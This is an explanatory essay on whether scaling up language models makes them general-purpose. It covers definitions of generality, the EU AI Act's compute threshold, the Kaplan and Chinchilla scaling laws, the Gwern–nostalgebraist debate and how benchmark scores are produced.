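# Does scaling up language models make them general-purpose? The evidence from use by non-experts

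## What it means for a language model to be general-purpose

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Because it can continue any text, people can give it almost any written task, such as translating a passage, writing a recipe, solving an arithmetic problem or drafting a letter to a landlord. Since the company OpenAI announced its model GPT-3 in 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether larger language models become general-purpose systems, able to do whatever an ordinary person asks in plain words, or only appear to. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and much of it is about what "general-purpose" means.

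### How language models work

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. During training, the model works through a very large body of text and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. For example, a good model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". If the actual next token got a low probability, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token would get a higher probability next time. A straight line on a graph has two parameters, its slope and its height, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. To write text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

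"Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the computation that training takes. The computation follows, roughly, from the other two. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, counted six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about twice as much work again to calculate the adjustments. For GPT-3 that gives

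computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

(The estimate ignores one component of the network, which usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total.)

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. For example, a user who enters "The sum of 13 and 2 is" presumably hopes for "15". In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues pointed out that "a number" would also make sense as a continuation but would be useless.

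A user can pose a task with or without solved examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Translate into French: cheese". A few-shot prompt puts solved examples first, as in "dog: chien; house: maison; cheese:". The examples make the wanted continuation more likely without changing the model's parameters. Before few-shot prompting, developers usually retrained a model for each new task on thousands of labelled examples or more, whereas the few-shot prompts of Brown and colleagues typically held between 10 and 100. Someone still has to write those examples, but they improve results. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with a full prompt. Brown and colleagues thought that a single example, or sometimes none, made the fairest comparison with people, who can often take up a new task from one spoken sentence.

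A base model has only been trained to predict text, so it may respond to a request by continuing the document in which the request would appear. Moreno Casares and colleagues show two examples from GPT-3, without stating which version they used. In the first, the prompt introduces a song for a two-year-old and ends with "goes like this:", and GPT-3 writes a song. In the second, the prompt is an instruction to write a song about a skateboarding cat and a dog with a ball, and GPT-3 continues, "This is your chance to be creative!" That is a reasonable prediction, since a teacher or the organiser of a writing contest might well write that sentence next. To make a model write the song instead, developers use instruction training, which trains it further on demonstrations of requests carried out and on people's preferences between answers.

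### Generality as an open range of tasks

Moreno Casares and colleagues define generality as "the capability of solving a range of tasks, up to some difficulty". They distinguish this from Alan Turing's imitation game, which judges a machine by how well it passes for a person in conversation. They contrast general-purpose systems with the digital assistants on phones and kitchen speakers, which also take orders in ordinary language but can only do tasks their developers provided for, such as setting timers and playing songs. A fixed list of tasks makes reliability and safety much easier to manage, which is a large part of why developers came to prefer it. In their view, a system is general-purpose only when the range of tasks is completely open.

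The definition covers both the range of tasks a system can do and how difficult those tasks are. A pocket calculator multiplies twelve-digit numbers but can do nothing with a list of ingredients. A program that manages two-digit sums, passable recipes and simple letters is a worse calculator but a more general system. The definition also has to limit difficulty, because everyone fails at a long enough multiplication and no human being would otherwise count as general. If that limit is low enough, however, almost any chatbot would qualify.

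Generality comes in degrees, and the degree depends on choices about tasks and their difficulty. The proposed definition uses a probability distribution over everyday tasks, which describes how often each kind of task comes up, and a measure of how hard each instance is. A shopkeeper and a solicitor would choose different distributions, so they could agree about every output of the same model and still disagree about whether it is general.

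The same paper explains that a program that predicts text can have some generality because people's writing is full of questions followed by answers and requests followed by the thing requested. A program that continues text as a person would, on every subject people write about, will therefore often do the task it is given. The paper suggests that prompting a language model might be the closest thing to a general-purpose system that AI had produced, but concludes from its own test with untrained users that GPT-3 fell far short of being one.

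### Four claims under one name

People who call a model general-purpose may be making any of four claims:

- Coverage: the model can do many different tasks, at least some of the time.
- Command understanding: the model identifies which task the user wants done.
- Reliability: on the tasks it covers, the model is right nearly every time.
- Benefit: a person does better with the model than without it.

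Coverage is the easiest to demonstrate, and demonstrations of it made GPT-3 famous. In a review of GPT-3's possible uses, Dale (2021) mentions poetry, chess, arithmetic and generating web page code from a plain description. Many of the impressive outputs were the best of several attempts. For example, the *Guardian*'s editors assembled the GPT-3 essay they published from the best parts of eight essays. Outputs selected this way are evidence that a model can do a task, but not of how often it succeeds.

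A model understands a command, in the sense Moreno Casares and colleagues use, if it identifies the right task. This doesn't require understanding the language, just as a dog can fetch the slippers when told to without understanding English. They distinguish command understanding from competence, the ability to do a task once the model has identified it, because the two kinds of failure look alike from outside but differ in how dangerous they are. Asked for the ingredients of a "brownie bomb", a model that is bad at recipes might return a bad dessert recipe, while a competent model that misunderstands the command might return instructions for an explosive. Unclear requests can also cause failures. Brown and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash without specifying the columns, where a human helper might also have to guess.

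Dale called GPT-3 an "unreliable narrator" because it often answered questions correctly and often did not, and readers who did not already know the answer could not tell which. His conclusion that if you cannot trust some of the answers you cannot trust any of them seems too strong, since people make good use of weather forecasts that they know are sometimes wrong. A tool's usefulness depends on how often it makes errors, how much harm they do and how easily a reader can catch them. Dale's own examples fit this view better than they fit his conclusion. He was fairly comfortable with tools that draft an email for its sender to accept, edit or throw away, but wary of one that turned legal language into plain English, because the people who need such a tool cannot check its output.

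Benefit is the claim that matters to the person at the keyboard, and Moreno Casares and colleagues give it a precise form. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and answers, the cost of doing *n* similar tasks is

without the model: *n* × (*L* + β*G*)

with the model: α*D* + *n* × (*L* + γ(*W* + *U*) + δ*V*)

*L* is the loss from a poor result, which usually differs between the two lines. *G* is the effort of doing the task oneself. *D* is the effort of working out how to phrase the prompt, which the user does only once. *W* is the effort of writing the prompt for each case, *U* is the effort of finding the answer in the output, and *V* is the effort of checking it. The Greek letters are weights that convert minutes and quality into a common unit. The model is worth using when the second total is lower.

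Suppose a parent gives a model the household's income and some thirty bills and asks for a monthly plan. The model returns a tidy table under sensible headings, so it can handle the task and has identified what was asked. But it treats a car insurance bill of €900 every six months as a yearly bill. It therefore sets aside €75 a month instead of €150, which leaves the family €450 short after six months.

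Suppose this parent could have updated last year's spreadsheet in 40 minutes. With the model, typing in the bills takes 15 minutes, copying the plan out takes 5, and checking every line takes 25. A parent who does all this catches the mistake but takes 45 minutes, 5 more than the spreadsheet needed. Skipping the check saves 20 minutes, but the parent runs into the mistake later. In both cases, coverage holds but benefit does not.

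A budget with one wrong line may well help someone who has no spreadsheet and has put off making a budget for years. Benefit depends on what the user would otherwise have done, so inspecting the model's answers can't establish it. A model can also be reliable without being useful. One that always gets the price of a two-for-one offer right saves nobody any time, while a parent who wants a silly song can read three bad ones in a minute and keep the fourth.

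### Scale alone, or scale plus further training

A second ambiguity concerns what makes a model general. Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling up language models greatly improves task-agnostic, few-shot performance", and they meant base models. They trained eight, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and did not train any of them further for the tasks. Their finding could be read as saying that scale alone makes models general, so that enlarging the base model is enough. A more modest claim is that scale supplies the abilities, while instruction training lets people use them through ordinary requests.

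Evidence about one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. If an instruction-trained assistant does well with the public, that supports the claim about scale plus further training, but it doesn't show how the base model would have done. If a base model answers a request for a song with a word of encouragement, that is evidence against scale alone and hardly bears on the combination. Few-shot scores are hard to interpret because the person who wrote the examples helped specify the task. The 2022 test by Moreno Casares and colleagues used davinci-instruct, a variant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, so its poor results do not bear on scale alone. A clean comparison would give the same plain requests to models of several sizes, each with and without instruction training.

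### Scale as a legal sign of generality

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models, so it has to define which models count. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. Models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market are exempt. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, adds that models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data should count as general.

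The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies a rule of thumb for checking their own models, because nobody could draw up a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must perform. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose computation because it combines parameters and data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final text with the consultation draft, which set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²². The Commission explains that it based the draft figure on smaller models from academic and non-profit groups, which it judged unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

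Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations, about three times the Commission's threshold. Models closer to the threshold are more instructive. The figures below for GPT-3 come from Brown and colleagues, and those for the two models the Commission doesn't name come from the annex to its guidelines.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
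| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | yes |
| GPT-3, 13-billion version | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | no |
| Unnamed model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | no |
| Unnamed model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | yes |

The recital's threshold of a billion parameters and the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ operations classify Model C and the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 differently. Model C is too small for the recital but meets the guidelines' threshold, because its developers trained it on 120 times as much text as GPT-3. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 far exceeds the recital's threshold but took well under 10²³ operations to train. These cases make it hard to argue that either number measures generality directly. The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions both ways. A model that took 10²⁴ operations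 to train but only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while a model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the EU's AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, changed other definitions in Article 3 but not the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

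Of the four claims, the legal definition includes only coverage and, through the word "competently", some measure of reliability. It does not require that members of the public be able to get the model to do the right task, or that they benefit from it. The threshold also does not distinguish a base model from an instruction-trained one. All operations used to update the parameters count towards it, whatever the training is for, so GPT-3 would have crossed it with text-prediction training alone.

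## Why larger models were expected to become general

By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, its researchers had measured how a language model's predictions improve as the model grows. The improvement was regular enough to forecast for models not yet built. Many readers of Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper took this as a reason to expect that scale alone would produce general-purpose systems. That conclusion needs further premises, and the most disputed one concerns how much ability each affordable increase in scale adds.

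### What the scaling laws measure

The measurements are of the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. For each token in a test text, researchers compute the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, based on the tokens before it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens.

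Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law. With enough text, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whatever the model's size. The design of the network hardly mattered by comparison. For example, the ratio of its width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. The loss on other kinds of text fell roughly in step with the loss on text like that used in training.

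A power law with a small exponent also means diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 when they split computation optimally between parameters and text. With that exponent, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computation (2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰).

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using most of any increase in computation to train a larger model. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built very large models, including one with 530 billion parameters, and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

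### Parameters and text

This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The two studies disagreed partly because of how they timed the adjustments made during training, which are large at first and small towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for every run, whatever its length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Many of their models were also very small.

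Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula, where ^ marks a power:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the unpredictability of text itself, since nobody can be sure how a sentence that starts "My favourite colour is" will end. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

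The published estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(175 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(300 billion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00.

For Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusion, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives

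L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

(The formula describes models trained on DeepMind's collection of text, so the first figure is a prediction for a model of GPT-3's size, not a measurement of GPT-3.)

GPT-3's avoidable loss comes mostly from training on too little text. According to these estimates, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.94, which Chinchilla reaches with fewer than half of GPT-3's parameters. Lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.94 raises the typical probability of the right token only from 13.5% to 14.4%, but these probabilities multiply, so over a passage of 100 tokens the better model gives the actual text about 700 times the probability.

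The estimates needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published graph, fitted the formula again and got a considerably different result. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the results differed because the original fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them, and so had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents in the published version had made the fit even worse.

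| Fit | Model | Unavoidable loss (E) | From limited parameters | From limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-3's size | 1.69 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Original | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Corrected | GPT-3's size | 1.82 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Corrected | Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The correction strengthened the practical advice. The original formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. The corrected formula gives about 20, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. The claim about an infinitely large model doesn't quite hold, because in the corrected fit such a model would reach a loss of 1.95, slightly better than Chinchilla's.

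Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer. The 0.6-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's annex was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. A newer model can therefore be smaller than an older one despite using far more computation in training.

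### From better prediction to general ability

The best-known argument that larger models would become general came from the essayist Gwern, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* after the release of GPT-3 in 2020. According to the hypothesis, intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a very large scale. Gwern had expected the gains from size to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters, but they had not tailed off with GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 had also learned to pick up tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

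Gwern suggested a mechanism, using arithmetic as an example. A network can lower its loss by memorising common sums, which is the easiest thing to learn from a small body of text. But it can't memorise every sum on the internet. With enough text, a general procedure for adding takes up less room than a list of answers and predicts better, so training eventually favours the procedure.

The clearest statement of the whole argument comes from someone who rejected it. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft by a pseudonymous blogger who had read tens of thousands of samples from GPT models, reconstructed it from Gwern and others in four premises:

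1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computation and text, without any new ideas.
2. It could keep falling until only the unpredictability of the text remains.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Feasible increases in scale make models more capable fast enough to matter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three. The first is what the scaling laws describe, at least within the range that researchers have measured. The second is harder to check. *E* is an extrapolation from models that are still well above it, and correcting the fit moved it by 0.13, at least twice the predicted difference between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. Nor can the fit show that *E* belongs to the text. If there are patterns that this type of network can never learn, the formula counts them as unavoidable too.

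The third premise depends on how much there is to predict in the training text, which includes mathematics textbooks, translations between obscure pairs of languages and debates between leading economists. A model that can't produce the next step of a proof or the next argument in a debate loses some accuracy. However, people also write a lot of nonsense, and a perfect predictor has to reproduce it. As nostalgebraist points out, much of the skill is working out which mistakes a given writer would make, and making them. A model could therefore have an ability but rarely use it for the user.

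nostalgebraist parted company with the enthusiasts over speed. Suppose that the first three premises are true, but that most of the abilities people care about depend on the last tiny sliver of loss above *E*. In the corrected formula, halving a model's avoidable loss takes about 7 times the parameters and 7 times the text, and so nearly 50 times the computation. If the important abilities appeared only in the last thousandth of Chinchilla's avoidable loss, that would take ten halvings, or almost 10¹⁷ times the computation. The argument would be correct and of no practical interest.

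Gwern had seen this difficulty. In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Gwern admits that the theoretical argument had always felt "too much like a magic trick", and that it might have required more text than exists. GPT-3 seemed so much more capable than GPT-2 that it changed Gwern's mind, so the case for the fourth premise is empirical.

Chinchilla later provided some more evidence that small reductions in loss can come with visible gains on tasks, even before loss nears its minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a quarter as much text, using the same amount of computation. The original formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss would be less than 3% below Gopher's. Yet on MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla's developers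 had also changed a few details of the training procedure, so the formula may not account for the whole gain.

### Better at the task, or better at guessing the task

A model can score higher because it understands commands better or because it is more competent at the task, and nostalgebraist's main objection is that people tend to credit only competence. Suppose a small model identifies the task in 50% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right, so it scores 30%. A larger model identifies the task in 90% of its attempts and also gets 60% of those right, so it scores 54%. A reader of the results would conclude that the larger model was much better at the task, though the two are equally competent.

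Something like this seems to have happened with translation. Janus, another pseudonymous writer, tried to reproduce GPT-3's French-to-English translation results and found that in many of the failures on prompts without examples, the model produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. The examples in a few-shot prompt helped mainly by making it clear that someone wanted a translation, which is more plausible than that GPT-3 learned French from a few dozen sentences. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, likewise concluded that examples can work by "locating an already learned task", and found that well-written prompts without examples sometimes did significantly better than prompts with examples.

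The same problem makes small models look worse than they are. OpenAI's researchers had reported that only larger models could tell a question about the second American president from one about the first. nostalgebraist instead gave GPT-2 a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at which names the model ranked as most likely to come next. The smaller versions often ranked the right name in the top ten, even if not first.

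nostalgebraist wanted researchers to test models more as biologists test mice, by putting food at the end of the maze. For a language model, that means training it briefly on the task, which removes any doubt about what the experimenter wants. This is known as fine-tuning, and on this kind of test much smaller models did surprisingly well. Brown and colleagues had compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. BERT-Large, after fine-tuning, averaged 69.0. GPT-3, with examples in the prompt, averaged 71.8. The best fine-tuned model reached 89.0.

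nostalgebraist drew a dilemma from this. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompted scores suggested, or a 500-fold increase in size had bought almost nothing.

The comparison was lopsided, though. BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 needed fewer than eight per task to overtake it. Other results partly address this imbalance. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), a small model called ALBERT, trained on a few examples per task, did about as well as the largest GPT-3 and 18 points better than a GPT-3 version of roughly the same size. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) used no fine-tuning. DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 68.4 with a single example in the prompt, against 68.9 for GPT-3. Fine-tuning raises DeBERTa's score by more than 20 points, so a model can clearly be much more competent than its score from prompting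 suggests.

These results show that the abilities SuperGLUE tests don't require 175 billion parameters. They say less about generality. Fine-tuning fits a model to a task that someone has chosen in advance and collected examples for, and a person who wants help with a letter to the landlord can do neither. What GPT-3 offered was passable performance on most of the eight tests, and on a great many other things, with nothing but a change of prompt. (On one of the eight, a choice between two answers, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.)

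In a comment on the draft, Janus agreed with nostalgebraist that prompts are often ambiguous and that models don't always use the abilities they have, but expected both problems to become easier to solve as models grew, because larger models are easier to steer. OpenAI's instruction-trained models already carried out one-line commands quite reliably, while base models reacted to them chaotically. Janus didn't say outright that getting better at guessing the intended task is a gain in its own right, but it follows. Users benefit whether a model gets better at identifying the task or at doing it, so a model that goes from 30% to 54% is more useful to them in either case.

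This matters for forecasts, however, because gains from better guessing the task are limited. A model that already identifies the task 95% of the time can raise its score by only about a twentieth through better guessing, no matter how large it gets. Extrapolating a curve that consists mostly of such gains will therefore overestimate what larger models can do.

Janus's own data also show how much users still had to guess at prompts in 2021. GPT-3 sorted a list of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain language, 50% of the time with ten examples, and 76% of the time when the prompt imitated the documentation of a computer program. The documentation prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. A programmer might think of it, but most people would describe the task in plain language.

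janus made a second argument, which supports the fourth premise more directly. Many tasks take a long chain of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each token acceptably right, it completes a 100-token task about three times in 100,000. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Steady progress in prediction could therefore turn a useless system into a useful one within a fairly narrow range of scale. Such thresholds may also explain some sudden jumps in benchmark scores. nostalgebraist thought this a good argument but noted that it depends on the error rate happening to fall in that range, and that in ordinary prose an odd word rarely ruins the result.

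### "Impactful, but banal"

nostalgebraist's own forecast was that future language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, and people would make wonderful things with them. But they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and although they would sound more and more as if they were reasoning abstractly, little would come of it. By the time the draft appeared in November 2021, its author no longer fully endorsed every claim in it.

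*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, written soon afterwards, gave a different reason for a similar view. It argued that models like GPT-3 fill in the gaps between examples they were trained on, but have trouble finding principles that hold beyond those examples, like the one Galileo found for the pendulum. GPT-3 had scored 35% on multiple-choice questions in conceptual physics, where guessing gives 25%. The essay predicted better video game characters, summaries, translation and code completion over the following year.

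The first half of nostalgebraist's forecast has held up well, but the half about abstract reasoning has not. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recounts that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. GPT-3 could not have produced such a proof, and it would be strange to call the result banal.

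This does not count against another of nostalgebraist's predictions, that larger models will go longer without a mistake but fail just as senselessly when they do fail. The draft's example is a GPT-3 plot summary in which Professor Dumbledore dies and later appears alive in the hospital wing. A system that can prove theorems could still occasionally make mistakes like this.

### What "scaling" came to mean

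The models of 2026 differ from GPT-3 in more than their number of parameters and amount of training text, so we can't tell from their successes what a larger base model would have done. Those successes therefore don't establish that the enthusiasts were right about the fourth premise.

Developers have added at least three things besides the training on people's preferences that makes assistants polite and obliging. One is reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics and programming, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Another is longer reasoning during use, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, and often corrects them, before it answers. The third is access to tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. If a model multiplies large numbers by calling a calculator, it solves the user's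 problem, but its answer is little evidence of what its parameters contain.

A language model uses more computation when it reasons for longer before answering. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model of GPT-3's size needs about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations to write an answer of 100 tokens. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about a hundred times as many, with no change to its parameters or training. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has no term for this extra computation. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed separately that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning. The two effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of the extra time.

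In 2020, "scaling" meant using more parameters, text and computation to train a model to predict text. Today it may also mean more reinforcement learning or more computation per question, so people who disagree about whether scaling worked may be talking about different things.

Both sides of the 2021 exchange had expected additions to the language model. Janus saw GPT as the seed of a more capable system that people would build around it. When introspecting, nostalgebraist often noticed a babbler that produces plausible sentences and a critic that rejects most of them, but did not think that everyone reasons this way. GPT had only the babbler, and each sentence it wrote became part of the text it had to continue. nostalgebraist took this as weak evidence that a language model would work better inside a larger procedure. Models that check and revise their reasoning seem to partly address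 this problem, but that ability came from further training and not from size alone.

Whether the record supports Gwern's hypothesis depends on which version is meant. The four premises concern the loss on text. Testing them would take a series of ever larger base models, with no reinforcement learning or tools, each briefly trained on the tasks so that guessing played no part. Gwern's own wording was broader. It covered simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience, and the essay's examples included systems that learned to play Go or control a robot hand by reinforcement learning. Progress since 2021 fits this broader version fairly well.

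Recent accounts of the original scaling laws are more cautious than early ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses diminishing returns, since each doubling of parameters or text lowers the loss by only a few percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental settings. On that view, the smooth curves of 2020 are a good guide to a somewhat larger model of the same kind, but a poor guide to one trained differently.

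## What benchmarks show about breadth

The scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but they don't directly show what it can do for people. For evidence about abilities, people on both sides of the argument turned to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A score of 70% on a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that the model can do 70% of the tasks people bring to it. The people who build and run a test make several decisions before scoring it, and most of these make the test less like an ordinary request.

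### How a score is made

Test builders need items that a person or, preferably, a computer can mark. This favours sums, short facts and exam questions over tasks such as writing a letter to a landlord. Every question in MMLU, for example, is multiple-choice. Some builders also select for difficulty. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, they looked for items that language models got wrong but people found easy (people score 95.6%). A model's HellaSwag score is therefore a poor guide to how often it picks the wrong ending in general.

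The format of the prompt can affect a benchmark score a lot. When Brown and colleagues had spare questions to practise on, they tried different numbers of solved examples in the prompt and used the number that worked best. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples and 86.4% with a set of examples that presented the task as filling in a blank. With only one such example it got 72.5%, and the full set lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0%. A user usually writes one prompt, has no practice questions with known answers, and never finds out what a different prompt would have produced.

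On multiple-choice tests, the researchers calculated the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option as a continuation, usually adjusting for length, and took the most probable one as its answer. GPT-3 did not have to write anything. A model can therefore get full marks even if it would have written another question or a word of encouragement instead of an answer, and that reply is all a user would see.

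Finally, someone takes an average. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, looked at what this hides by giving one task 20 times to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model for programming. The task came from a 2016 contest for statisticians: write a single program that estimates the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets. Three of the model's programs did not run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the human field, and none matched the best entries. Two had typical errors of over 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. (Those figures are themselves averages over all the datasets, so a handful of disastrous ones could account for them.)

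If doing as well as a middling expert counts as a pass, the model passed 40% of the time. That figure would be the same if the other twelve attempts had all been near misses. OpenAI has released better models since, but a pass rate still can't distinguish a slightly wrong answer from a ruinous one. Most benchmarks also ask each question only once, so they can't separate a model that always fails on 40% of the questions from one that fails on any question 40% of the time. (*Humanity's First Exam*, a test that Google researchers published in November 2026, repeats its questions.)

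### GPT-3 at eight sizes

Brown and colleagues tested all eight of their base models, so their results give an unusually full picture of how size affected models of that generation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, rounded to whole numbers, when the prompt included solved examples.

| Task | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
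| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 7 | 16 | 27 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 58 | 71 |
| Choosing an ending (HellaSwag) | 34 | 43 | 51 | 55 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 79 |
| Two-digit addition | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 56 | 100 |
| Removing symbols inserted in a word | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 27 | 67 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI, round 1) | 32 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 37 |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

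Most tasks behaved like the first two rows and improved smoothly. Addition and symbol removal stayed low for most of the range and then shot up. On ANLI, where guessing gives about 33%, seven of the eight models did no better than chance, and none of them could reverse a word. (A model processes tokens, not letters, which makes spelling tasks harder than they look.)

The last column exaggerates the jumps a little. Each model is about two or three times as large as the one before it, except for the largest, which is more than 13 times as large. But that larger gap can't explain the result for addition, which rose from 12% to 56% when the model doubled in size. The prompt also affected at which model size the jump occurred. With no examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 15%, and the big rise came with the largest model, which scored 77%.

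*Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 forum post, extrapolated these curves and predicted that about half of the tests, including HellaSwag, would level off and the other half, including trivia and arithmetic, would keep improving. One commenter replied that several of the flattening scores were already close to human level or to 100%, and that a percentage has to flatten eventually. Another thought that scores on the flat tests might still jump, as they had in arithmetic.

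That is more or less what happened with Word in Context, one of the tests on which the post expected scores to flatten. The task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it was the part of SuperGLUE on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected the cause might be GPT-3's design, which processes text only from left to right. However, Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

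### Emergent abilities

The PaLM result comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collects dozens of such cases and calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and better-than-chance scores on MMLU appeared only in models with 70 billion or more. If abilities arrive like this, no one can predict from tests on small models what a larger model will be able to do, and a model's failure at a task is weak evidence that a larger one would fail. This suited people who expected scale to produce generality.

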